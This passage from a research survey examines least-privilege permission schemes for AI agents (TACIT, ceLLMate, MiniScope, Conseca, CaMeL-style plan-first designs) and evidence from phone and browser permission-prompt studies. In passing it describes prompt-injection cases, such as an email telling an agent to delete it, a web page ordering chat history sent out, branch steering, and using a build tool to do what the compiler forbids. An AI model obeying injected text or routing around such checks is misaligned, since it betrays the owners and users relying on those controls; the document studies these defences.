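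TACIT can also control how the agent's program uses information after reading it. Files the owner marks as classified arrive inside a wrapper. The program may transform their contents only with code that the compiler can verify has no side effects, such as writing a file or sending a message. It may also pass the contents to a separate trusted model, whose answer comes back wrapped. The user can see the result, but the agent sees only a row of asterisks. An owner who can't predict which documents a task will require could therefore grant read access to a wide range of files and rely on the wrapper to prevent leaks.

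The wrapper makes some open-ended work harder, though. To keep secrets from leaking, it bars the code inside it from causing side effects, and opening a file counts as one. An agent therefore can't use a secret to decide which file to open next. In the sales investigation, it could not learn the warehouse's name from a classified report and then open that warehouse's mailbox. It would have to load every mailbox it might need and sort through them inside the wrapper.

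Odersky and colleagues ran their main safety test on a software project with a directory of secrets. They combined each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 malicious requests, for 131 trials per model. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked a secret, and they completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the legitimate tasks, respectively. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The design should prevent every leak if the compiler and library work correctly, so the completion rates are perhaps more informative.

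They also compared agents writing Scala with agents making ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On 300 real software issues, MiniMax resolved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary calls. The software issues are the more relevant test here because the agent has to find out which files to change. The result suggests that writing requests as Scala code lowers performance only slightly, if at all. It doesn't show what happens when a task unexpectedly requires something beyond what the agent was given, since the researchers supplied the codebase for each issue at the start.

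The compiler's guarantee also covers only the agent's own program. When that program runs an outside command, safety depends on which commands the owner has allowed. Odersky and colleagues mention Scala's build tool, sbt, as one that an owner might allow. A build tool runs code from the project it builds, so an agent that can edit the project may be able to use the build to do things the compiler would have refused in the agent's own program. Where security is critical, Odersky and colleagues recommend combining TACIT with a sandbox, which restricts the resources a running program can access.

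They expect the approach to extend to sub-agents. A parent could pass on a subset of its capabilities, and the compiler would reject any sub-agent's program that exceeded them, but they leave a full evaluation to future work. Their longest example has one agent, which compares a set of contracts and summarises the changes. Its environment provides a document database and one output file, and whoever writes that environment must know beforehand that the task will need nothing else.

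## How well a task's permissions can be predicted from its description

Several researchers have tested whether a model can predict the permissions a task will need from the user's request. Noyan ran the most direct test, using office tasks at a fictional company, and counted how often the predicted permissions were too broad or too narrow. Others have tried similar predictions for websites and services such as Gmail, or have made the agent commit to its whole plan before it reads anything from outside.

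### Office tasks at an invented company

The test tasks come from Noyan's earlier paper, which starts from a policy document for TechCorp, a fictional software company with six departments. A language model read the policy and wrote 600 requests that employees might send to an agent, some of them urgent and some with typos. The model had not seen the list of 15 possible permissions, so it couldn't tailor the requests to them. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the smallest set of permissions it required. The permissions are ones a real company could grant or withhold, such as reading GitHub or sending email outside the company. A typical request needed two to four.

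An expert reviewer then labelled 60 of the requests again, reading the same complete requests as the model but not seeing its answers. The reviewer and the model disagreed on at least one permission in 20 of the 60. After rechecking these 20, the reviewer attributed 10 disagreements to human error and 8 to model error, and couldn't settle the other 2. The reviewer and the model agreed on 97% of the individual yes-or-no decisions, partly because most permissions are plainly irrelevant to any given task.

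Noyan used 500 of the requests for training and held back 100 for testing. One of the models tested was RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Noyan fine-tuned it on the 500 labelled requests. Another was Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that was given only the list of permissions and six worked examples. The baseline was a simple method based on word frequencies.

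| Method | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

A task counts as over-granted or under-granted if even one permission is wrong. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Because one task can have both errors, the table gives only a range for how many of the 100 tasks each model predicted exactly right, which is 47 to 58 for Haiku and 56 to 77 for RoBERTa-large.

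These rates are rough because there were only 100 test tasks. An observed rate of 11% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, and 21% with about 14% to 30%. The study also didn't have an agent carry out the tasks. Noyan expects that if a task were granted too few permissions, the user would be prompted for the missing one or the task would fail, but the study doesn't measure how often an agent would have found another way to finish.

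### The trade-off between the two errors

Both models report a confidence for each permission, and the owner chooses how much confidence to require before granting it. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the model's confidence that the task needs permission *i*, and *τ*<sub>i</sub> is the threshold for that permission, the grant is

*G* = { *i* : *p*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *τ*<sub>i</sub> }.

Raising a threshold can only remove permissions from *G*, so it never adds an over-grant or fixes an under-grant. Noyan tried six settings. Two used the same threshold for every permission, and four required more confidence for riskier permissions.

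| Thresholds (high / medium / low risk) | RoBERTa-large: under-grants | RoBERTa-large: precision | Haiku: under-grants | Haiku: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.898 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 18% | 0.885 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 10% | 0.697 |

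Before running the experiments, Noyan committed to a standard for using such a classifier to block access in a real company: under-grants on fewer than 10% of tasks and precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. RoBERTa-large met the precision requirement at two settings, but at both it withheld a needed permission from at least a fifth of the tasks. Haiku never reached 0.90 precision. At its loosest setting it came very close to meeting the limit on under-grants, but it granted many more unneeded permissions.

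At the setting Noyan recommends (0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4), three permissions accounted for 58% of over-grants, and permission to read the database alone accounted for 25%. When Noyan used a fixed list instead of the classifier to decide permission for external email, precision rose to 0.940 and under-grants fell to 18%. But the remaining under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no similar change would bring them below 10%.

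Noyan attributes the errors to the list of permissions and concludes that a better classifier would help little. "Read the database" covers both harmless and sensitive records, and no classifier can separate them if the list doesn't. This may explain the risky over-grants, but it is a less convincing explanation for the under-grants, because dividing permissions more finely would give the classifier more distinctions to get wrong. Some of the apparent errors may also come from incorrect labels. The reviewer had found the labelling model wrong on 8 of 60 requests, or about 13%, while the standard would tolerate under-granting on only 10% of tasks.

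### What the 84.4% reduction measures

Noyan's headline result concerns exposure, meaning the permissions an attacker could use after taking over the agent. The comparison is with an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task. Each permission has a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the weights add up to 31. The reduction achieved by a grant *G* is the share of that weight which *G* leaves out:

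*E*(*G*) = (1/31) Σ<sub>i ∉ G</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>.

Limiting each agent to the permissions its department might use removed 27.9% of the weight on average. Adding RoBERTa-large's prediction for the individual task raised the average reduction to 84.4%. This is good evidence that a role needs far more access than any one of its tasks, at least when the tasks are as self-contained as these.

The score is weak evidence that the predictions were right, because the formula doesn't include what the task needs. A permission removed by mistake counts as much as one removed correctly, and an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Noyan points this out, and the results include an example. RoBERTa-large scored 84.2% without the departmental limits. Adding the limits raised the score by 0.2 points by removing one permission from each of two tasks that needed it, and under-grants rose from 21%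 to 23%.

The measure hardly distinguishes perfect prediction from a classifier that leaves a fifth of the tasks without all the permissions they need. RoBERTa-large's grants had an average weight of about 4.9, of which about 0.5 was unneeded, so the tasks needed at least 4.4 on average. Granting every task exactly what it needed would have removed at most about 86% of the weight. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed criteria for judging these mechanisms, and recommends that researchers report wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

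The departmental limits are simple envelopes drawn up from the company's own policy, and at first they had gaps. In the first version of the data set, Noyan found 46 cases in which a plausible request needed a permission outside its department's limit. For instance, only departments that wrote to outsiders could read email from outside the company, but engineers, security staff and analysts also received it. After Noyan widened some limits, clarified the policy and generated the requests again, 3 cases remained. Sample requests had exposed most of the gaps before any agent ran.

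The design's last set of rules forbids risky combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and contacting outside websites. When applied after RoBERTa-large, these rules never removed anything. Noyan then assumed the classifier had failed and applied the rules to the departmental limits before each task. The rules blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair, so a check when the agent tried to use the second permission would have let them through. Noyan didn't build that version, so this is a calculation, but it estimates how many legitimate tasks can be blocked needlessly by deciding too early.

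### Choosing among a website's ready-made policies

An agent that works through a web browser clicks and types instead of calling tools with clear meanings, and a click at one spot on the screen may read an email or delete it. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to the website, since these show what a click does. Each website's developers would publish a list of those requests with their meanings, along with ready-made policies such as "view the shopping cart" or "place an order up to a given amount".

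When the user types a task, a language model picks the websites involved. It then chooses the smallest sufficient set of policies for each site and fills in details such as a spending limit. The model receives only the user's request and the policies, so a hostile web page can't influence the choice. After the user reviews the result in a dialog, the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

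Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies for 209 tasks: 149 on shopping sites, 36 on travel sites and 24 on code-hosting sites. Two researchers labelled each task independently and then resolved any disagreements. GPT-5.1 chose exactly the right policies for 201 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 204 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 207 (96% to 99%). Filling in the policies' details was harder, and the models got both the policies and the details right on 26 to 31 of the 32 shopping tasks that required it.

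The score doesn't separate over-grants from under-grants, but the examples include both. When asked to create a board on a shopping site and then rename it, a model left out permission to rename. When asked to create a wishlist and add a sofa costing under $300, a model left out a permission the task needed and granted an unneeded one to add goods to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy mentioned a price limit.

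These results look far better than Noyan's, but the models were more capable and the tasks were more clearly specified. Meng and colleagues rewrote an existing collection of web tasks because many were under-specified. They added spending limits and made sure that each task was achievable on the site it named. In use, the system refuses a request like "purchase a coffee maker" because it doesn't specify where to buy one. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't choose permissions well for a request to follow the commands on a given website, and they doubt that a human expert could.

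Meng and colleagues did not measure whether agents still finish their tasks under the chosen policies. To test security, they ran the system on two tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. They then ran scripts that imitated a fully compromised agent attempting 12 different attacks. The policies blocked all 12 because each attack needed an action that the policy ruled out. An attack that posted a harmful comment would have succeeded, because the task required permission to comment. The system handles only single requests, and they leave longer exchanges, in which permissions would have to change, to future work.

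### Finding the smallest set for a known plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes permissions from the agent's own plan, a list of the calls it intends to make to services such as Gmail or Slack, rather than from the user's request. It finds the narrowest set of scopes that allows all of those calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available operations can be authorised in more than one way, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the narrowest set overall.

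They treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Let *x*<sub>v</sub> be 1 if the system selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *C*(*e*) be the scopes that permit call *e*. The system minimises

Σ<sub>v</sub> cost(*v*) · *x*<sub>v</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>v ∈ C(e)</sub> *x*<sub>v</sub> ≥ 1 for every call *e* in the plan.

Zhu and colleagues measure how broad a scope is by the number of operations it allows. They tested with requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications. Some requests needed a single operation, and others combined several services. When language models were asked to choose the smallest set of permissions directly, proprietary models found it in 70% to 83% of cases and open-source models in 20% to 34%. These results suggest using a solver, rather than a language model, to work out the permissions for a set of calls.

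Which scope is "smallest" still depends on how one measures size. One scope might let an agent list calendars and read events, while another lets it list calendars and read settings. Either is enough for a task that only lists calendars, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its costs to choose in such cases, and that it does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Counting the operations each scope allows would rank the two equally, even if the user cared much more about keeping events private.

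The larger difficulty is that the agent must have a plan first. Zhu and colleagues don't assume that this plan is complete. If the agent revises it, the system keeps the permissions already granted, computes the smallest addition the new plan needs, and asks the user to approve it. In their example, the user asks the agent to reply to the latest email about an event. The agent first plans only to list and read messages, and the user allows that. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent then plans to send a reply and delete the email, so the system asks for full access to Gmail, and the user refuses.

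This is a successful defence, as Zhu and colleagues say, but the task ends before anyone sends the reply. The user had asked for a reply in the first sentence of the request, so the need for permission to send was predictable, yet the agent's first plan left it out. That need came up later, together with the attacker's instruction. Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary tasks are unaffected because the agent's plan stays within what the user has granted, but that is true only if the user grants what each new plan requires. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate at which users had to confirm something ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user.

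### Writing a new policy for each request

A model can also write the policy itself instead of choosing from a ready-made list. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a policy generator reads the user's request, the documentation of the available tools and whatever context the developer trusts, then writes a policy for that task. An ordinary program checks every action the agent proposes against the policy. If the policy forbids an action, the program returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else or ask the user to confirm.

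This makes policies more flexible between tasks, but a policy generator shielded from hostile email also can't learn what a legitimate email requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that an agent under an attacker's influence could work out roughly what the policy allows and reach a harmful goal through a series of actions that each look innocent. Zhu and colleagues object to the generator itself, because telling a model in plain language to observe least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will.

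In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues aim for much finer permissions. In their model, a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob authorises that transfer and no other. The permission then depends almost entirely on how the task is worded. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that dividing a task into pieces this small can be ambiguous, and that someone who alters the request can obtain a wider permission.

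### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Plan-first designs require a stronger prediction than any of these, because they commit to the steps as well as the permissions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for developers, explains the pattern, in which a planner model turns the user's request into a list of steps before the agent reads any outside content. A separate executor then carries out the steps. If the task is to work out a total and email it, for example, the executor has only the calculator while it works out the total, and it gets the email tool only when it reaches the step that sends the result.

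Text that the agent reads after the plan is fixed can't add a step to it. If a web page contains an instruction to send the chat history to a stranger, the agent won't do so, because the plan has no such step. The page can still corrupt the data that passes from one step to the next. For example, an agent told to summarise a report and email it to the chief executive will send whatever an attacker has put in the report.

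CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system in this family. Meng and colleagues describe it as separating trusted from untrusted material and enforcing a flow of actions and data derived only from the trusted material. It builds on an earlier proposal to use one model that plans without seeing untrusted text and another that reads the text but can't call tools.

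Whether a task can be planned this way depends on what the outside content has to supply. For the refund to whoever sent money last week, the plan can list the steps in advance as "list the transactions, find the payment, send that amount back", and leave the name and the amount blank. A plan can also include a branch, such as paying an invoice only if it matches an order. But for the emailed to-do list, the plan can't include any steps after "read the list", because the design is meant to prevent emails from adding steps. The same is true of a build log that shows which repository to repair.

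Del Rosario and colleagues say this rigidity helps security but causes problems when the initial plan is flawed. They propose letting the planner revise the plan when a step fails. This recovers the lost tasks only if the planner receives some information about what the executor found, which lets outside content influence the plan. Having an intermediate model pass on only a short, structured answer reduces that influence but doesn't eliminate it. Michael and Roesner, citing CaMeL, likewise say it is hard to keep designs that separate privileges this way flexible while the agent is running.

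Foerster and colleagues later extended the idea to agents that operate a whole computer through its screen. Their plans include steps that check what is on the screen before acting. Meng and colleagues, who offer a rival design, say these agents remain vulnerable to branch steering, in which an attacker alters the screen so that the agent takes a legitimate branch of its plan at the wrong moment. Planning for more contingencies therefore lets the agent complete more tasks but gives an attacker more branches to choose from.

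Software work is a hard test for these separation designs because a repository's documentation is full of commands that a developer should run. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that nobody has tested how well the designs work there. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that applies the same principle to permissions. CapScope predicts a ceiling on authority for the whole task before any text from the repository is available, and sub-agents can receive only authority within that ceiling. If the ceiling is too low, the agent may not find out until it is well into the task.

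### Needs that the request doesn't mention

All the high scores come from tasks whose required permissions a reader can infer from the request. In Noyan's and ceLLMate's data, the correct answer is what a labeller judged necessary from the wording and some background. It therefore omits permissions whose need would appear only during the work, and a classifier that predicted them would be penalised for over-granting. For their simplest tasks, Zhu and colleagues had a model write a request for each operation, so the request almost certainly implies the operation.

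Task selection also removes hard cases. Meng and colleagues rewrote vague requests before testing. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* mentions that reviewers of another benchmark, ToolPrivBench, discarded scenarios in which it was unclear which of two tools had more privilege. These are sensible ways to get clean labels, but real users will still make vague requests.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* comes closer to open-ended work. In its tests, a model receives an instruction and a view of the computer's files, and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. The 120 tasks have human-checked labels and programs that test whether the agent can still do the job and whether attacks succeed. The models left out permissions that the tasks needed and granted others that went unused. Adjusting a threshold for granting permissions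 would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

Fixed limits affect some agents more than others. In *Permission Denied* (2026), 12 coding agents attempted a standard set of terminal tasks under increasingly strict company security policies, with restrictions such as limited network access and read-only files. The effect on performance and cost varied from model to model. Some predictions of a task's permissions may therefore look wrong only because one agent couldn't work around a limit that another could.

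Noyan gives an example of the needs that such tests leave out. An agent investigating a fault in a live system seems at first to need only the ticket that reports it. After reading the ticket, it needs the source code, and after reading the code, it needs to run a program to reproduce the bug. Noyan argues that an owner could grant all of this from the start and usually still withhold something, such as permission to post on Slack. That seems likely for this incident, though an agent that works on it for several hours may well need to message a colleague with a question.

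## What studies of phone, browser and desktop permission prompts found

When an advance grant leaves out something a task needs, the usual remedy is to ask the user. Critics of least privilege for agents expect users to stop reading such questions, and most of the evidence for this comes from older software. Android is an especially close comparison because Google replaced an advance grant with questions asked during use. Before version 6.0, Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. Since version 6.0, it has asked about sensitive permissions, such as access to location or text messages, when an app first tries to use them.

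### The list at installation

Google originally chose the permission list because it expected people who saw too many prompts to start saying "OK" to all of them. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether people read the list. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements. They also watched 25 people in the San Francisco Bay Area install apps on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security.

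In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 people looked (the 25th had never installed an app without help). Ten knew about the permissions list but didn't look at it, and the other ten didn't know it existed. The laboratory rate of 17% agrees with the survey, but the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

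Few people understood what they were accepting. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents could correctly pick out what each of three permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Laboratory participants also struggled with an app on their own phone, correctly describing 39% of its permissions on average. When asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

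Some people had apparently stopped paying attention to the permission list. Three of the ten who knew about it but didn't look at it volunteered that they used to read it. Another participant said she had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it. About 90% of apps displayed at least one permission at the time, so the list rarely helped anyone tell a suspicious app from an ordinary one.

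Five of the 25 could describe a particular occasion when they had decided against an app because of its permissions, though two of the five understood permissions very poorly. In the survey, 57% said they had done this at least once, which is probably an exaggeration. Felt and colleagues suggest that a few attentive users might protect the rest by writing reviews. Reviews would not help with an agent's request to read a particular file, because nobody else has seen that request.

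These results are evidence against granting permissions in advance as well as against prompts. Most people ignored the permission list, even though it appeared only once per app and never interrupted their work. It also appeared before they had used the app, when they had little idea what each permission was for.

### Questions asked during use

Asking for permission at the moment of use gives people more information to decide with, but apps use their permissions too often for a phone to ask every time. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources. Earlier work had recommended asking about 12 permissions at run time. Apps used those 12 to reach sensitive data, mostly the phone's location, 5,111 times per person per day, or about once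 every 17 seconds.

Three-quarters of all the requests came when users had no sign that the app was running, often with the screen off.

At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of the 12 permissions. They said they would have blocked 35% of 423 such requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data for what it was doing. They would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% of requests from apps they couldn't. The statistical model that best fitted their answers included the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the type of permission did not improve the fit.

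This is good evidence that people judge a request partly by whether it fits what they are doing. A user may want an app to read their location while they are looking at a map, but not an hour later. Roesner and colleagues' system-supplied buttons, described earlier, explicitly tie access to what the user is doing, but they work only when a user's action prompts the access.

Android 6.0 adopted a compromise called ask-on-first-use. It asks once for each combination of app and permission, then applies the answer to later requests as a standing rule. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tested how well such a rule matches what people want. Participants' phones asked them about once a day for six weeks whether they would have allowed an access that had just happened. The analysis covers 4,224 answers from the 131 people who took part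 for more than 20 days.

Participants would have refused 60% of the requests. This figure doesn't show that people had become stricter since 2015, because the sampling favoured the most frequent requests. More than half of the questions concerned nearby Wi-Fi networks, whose names can reveal where a phone is. The prompt also made clear that the answer would have no effect, whereas someone whose map stops working after a real refusal may well change their mind.

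To simulate ask-on-first-use, the researchers compared each person's first answer for an app and permission with that person's later answers. For the median person, the first answer matched 84.6% of the later ones, and the rule required about 12 prompts during the study. Allowing everything at installation matched only 25%. If these answers reflect what people would really choose, asking once is clearly better than granting every permission in advance.

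The rule worked better for participants who made few distinctions between requests. Just over half allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and their first answer was right about 93% of the time. For the others, who varied their answers with the circumstances, it was right only 64% of the time. The rule probably does worse on real phones than in the simulation, because many first requests reveal nothing sensitive, and a user who approves a harmless request also approves the serious ones that follow.

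### Predicting what a person would answer

If people's answers follow a pattern, software could learn it and ask less often. Wijesekera and colleagues trained a model on other participants' answers and added each new user's own answers as they arrived. After 12 prompts, its predictions matched 96.8% of the user's later answers. People who nearly always gave the same answer needed only about six prompts.

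The model needed some of the user's own answers to predict the rest well. When it was trained only on the other 130 people's answers, it was right 66.6% of the time overall and 56.2% of the time for people whose answers varied, which is little better than chance. For 10 of the 131 people, the model still had low confidence in some of its predictions after 12 prompts, and its median accuracy for this group was about 60%.

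Two assumptions limit the result. The researchers treated each answer as the person's true preference, so a model trained on careless answers would reproduce them. They also assumed that nobody was trying to manipulate the model. An app maker who knew that people tolerate requests from visible apps could make the app visible when it requested permission.

### Repetition and habituation

The studies of Android's permission list show that people ignored it, but they can't separate the effect of repetition from lack of interest or understanding. Research on Windows has the same problem. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which makes programs run with limited rights until the user approves a request for administrator rights. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov studied and interviewed 45 users of Vista and Windows 7 for *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010). They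 concluded that 69% did not use the feature correctly. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of an account with fewer rights. Someone who doesn't know why the prompt matters may click through it the first time, before repetition has any effect.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues studied the effect of repetition on its own by scanning people's brains while showing them the same security warnings several times. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a person saw a warning and continued to fall after that. This weakening response to something repeated is called habituation, and warnings that changed their appearance produced less of it.

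People may respond less to a familiar picture without making worse decisions. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues came closer to testing the effect on decisions in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), which included a three-week field experiment with permission warnings shown as people installed phone apps. People heeded the warnings less over time, and the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance varied. A new colour or layout may get someone to look again, but it adds no information about the request.

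### Browser warnings that most people heeded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provides the best evidence that people can respond sensibly to security messages. Akhawe and Felt used usage reports from Firefox and Chrome to measure how people responded to 25.4 million warnings. Each warning filled the page and advised the user to turn back, but let them continue. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

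| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake built to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people did not click through the warning. Earlier laboratory studies had generally found much higher click-through rates for SSL warnings, but many of them tested older designs. In one study, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to continue. Akhawe and Felt observed ordinary browsing, but only by people who had agreed to share usage data.

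A likely reason for the difference between warnings is how often each one is right. The list of malicious and fake sites that both browsers used had very few false alarms, so turning back was nearly always correct. SSL warnings also appear when a harmless site has misconfigured its security. Someone who continues past one may have ignored it, or may know the site is safe.

Users' response to a warning seems to depend on its credibility, even among warnings of the same kind. The share of users who clicked through Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while the share for Firefox's warning hardly changed. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a malicious address, Chrome blocked the whole page with a warning, whereas Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Akhawe and Felt think Chrome users sometimes didn't believe a warning about a site they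 trusted.

The large gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered a user's decision to continue by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90%, although the person made the same choices. Repeated warnings may also have taught Chrome users to pay less attention. Chrome also prevented people from continuing to some important sites, so its count left out warnings they would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

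Extra clicks seem to have made little difference. Continuing past Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, but 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. The information in the warning may have mattered more. Chrome's SSL warning showed the specific problem on the main page, and click-through rates ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an unknown issuer. Firefox put the details in a later dialog, and the type of problem hardly affected what people did.

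Expertise did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt take to be more technical on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, so this is only weak evidence that programmers may be no more careful than anyone else with an agent's prompts.

### Chrome's quieter notification prompts

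Websites can ask users for permission to send notifications, and users usually refuse. Bilogrevic and colleagues (2021) report in *"Shhh...be quiet!"* that these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. Users granted 10% of them on desktop computers and 21% on Android. In 2020, Chrome introduced a less intrusive prompt for users who tended to refuse and for websites whose requests tended to be refused.

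The researchers compared the old and new designs in an experiment with more than 40 million users and 100 million prompts. The new design reduced unnecessary actions on prompts by up to 30% and changed the share of requests people granted by less than 5%. This is strong evidence that software can interrupt people less without overriding many of their choices.

Chrome's quiet prompt worked under favourable conditions, however. Users usually answered "no", and anyone who overlooked the prompt received no notifications and went on reading the page. An agent that gets no answer may be unable to continue. And if users approve most of agents' requests, copying Chrome's approach of defaulting to the usual answer would mean silently granting requests, which is much riskier than silently refusing them.

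### What makes a prompt worth reading

People gain less from reading permission prompts carefully when fewer of the prompts deserve a refusal. Suppose a prompt takes 10 seconds to read properly and one in 1,000 deserves a refusal. A careful reader spends nearly three hours for each bad request they catch, while someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. If one prompt in five deserves a refusal, the careful reader spends only 50 seconds per bad request. People who ignore the first kind of prompt aren't foolish, even though the one bad request might do great harm.

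Removing prompts therefore helps most when their answers are obvious. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions with no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device. A system can also show fewer prompts by covering more with each one, such as asking for full access to email instead of permission to send one message, but this makes the right answer harder to find.

People also need to know how a request relates to their work. On Android, they were more willing to allow access by an app that was visible to them, and often objected when they didn't understand why it needed the data. An explanation in the prompt can give them some of this information, but it can also persuade them to agree. The 2015 study by Wijesekera and colleagues cites research on iPhones in which people were significantly more likely to grant a request when the app's developer had added an explanation. A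 language model can produce a plausible explanation for nearly anything, including an action suggested by an injected instruction. This supports Parkinson and colleagues' proposal to base the explanation on facts from a trusted component.

### How far the findings apply to agents

The effect of repetition probably carries over to agents, since it depends on the person rather than the software showing the prompt. Some of the other evidence depends on features of phones that agents don't share.

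Ask-on-first-use works because "this app wants your location" means roughly the same thing each time. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and the 2017 study needed only ten. An agent, however, may write a command nobody has run before. Approval for that exact command will seldom apply again, while approval for running commands in general may cover both listing files and deleting them. Somebody has to define a category between these extremes, and the phone studies offer little guidance on how.

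Answering an agent's prompts also requires different knowledge from answering a phone's. People are the best judges of whether a weather app should know where they live, because that is largely a matter of preference. Whether a command will damage a database is a technical question, which the user may be unable to answer however carefully they read the command. Felt and colleagues found that most people struggled with short labels for a fixed list of permissions, so a long command will probably be harder still.

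Agent prompts also differ in timing. The phone studies found that people use what they are doing at the time to judge a permission request, but someone who leaves an agent to work for several hours isn't doing anything related to its requests. They have to either keep returning to answer prompts or go through a queue of them later and work out why the agent requested each permission. Leaving the agent waiting also wastes the time it was supposed to save, which gives users a reason to approve broadly before they leave. The phone studies didn't test this situation.

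Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, make a similar argument against copying either of Android's systems. They instead trained a model to predict people's preferences, using written scenarios in which 205 people decided which data a future assistant could share with its tools. The model combined each person's past answers with those of similar people and predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any past answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, almost the same as the phone model's under similar conditions.

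At 85.1% accuracy, the model gets about one decision in seven wrong, so a task that involves 20 pieces of personal data would produce about three mistakes on average. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when Wu and colleagues counted only high-confidence predictions, but the remaining decisions would still have to be made some other way. The study also covers only data sharing, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict which commands a person would let an agent run. The participants themselves often granted too much or too little.

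## What users of deployed agents do with permission prompts

Wu and colleagues asked people about an assistant they had never used. Coding agents now have millions of users, and the companies that run them can record which requests users approve and which settings they change. This data can be used to test the critics' three predictions of broad grants, constant prompts and disabled checks directly. Most of the published data covers one product, Claude Code, and comes from its maker, Anthropic.

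### Approval rates in Claude Code

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can run a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent prompts the user before editing a file, running tests or executing other commands. The user can then approve the action once or allow it from then on.

In March 2026, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This is apparently the vendor figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, gives the figure as 97%.

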